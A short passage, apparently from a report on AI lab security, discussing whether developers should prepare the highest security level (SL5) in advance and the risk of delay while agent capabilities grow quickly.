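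Nevo and the Task Force both try to avoid the choice for now, as they want developers and governments to prepare SL5 without necessarily using it. Nevo argues that this preparation would not in itself slow AI progress. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online essay addressed to a company's security chief, adds that a solution adopted in a hurry would hurt productivity more than one developed in advance. That is plausible, since a team preparing early could test its package mirrors and replace unsuitable tools while it still had an outside connection to fall back on.

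The weakness of this plan is the delay between deciding to move and being ready. Six months is fast for moving a whole research operation, but the share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could complete doubled in seven months. A developer that waited for clear proof of danger might spend most of the move with a more dangerous model still on connected machines. Otherwise, it might have to pause work on that model, as OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026.
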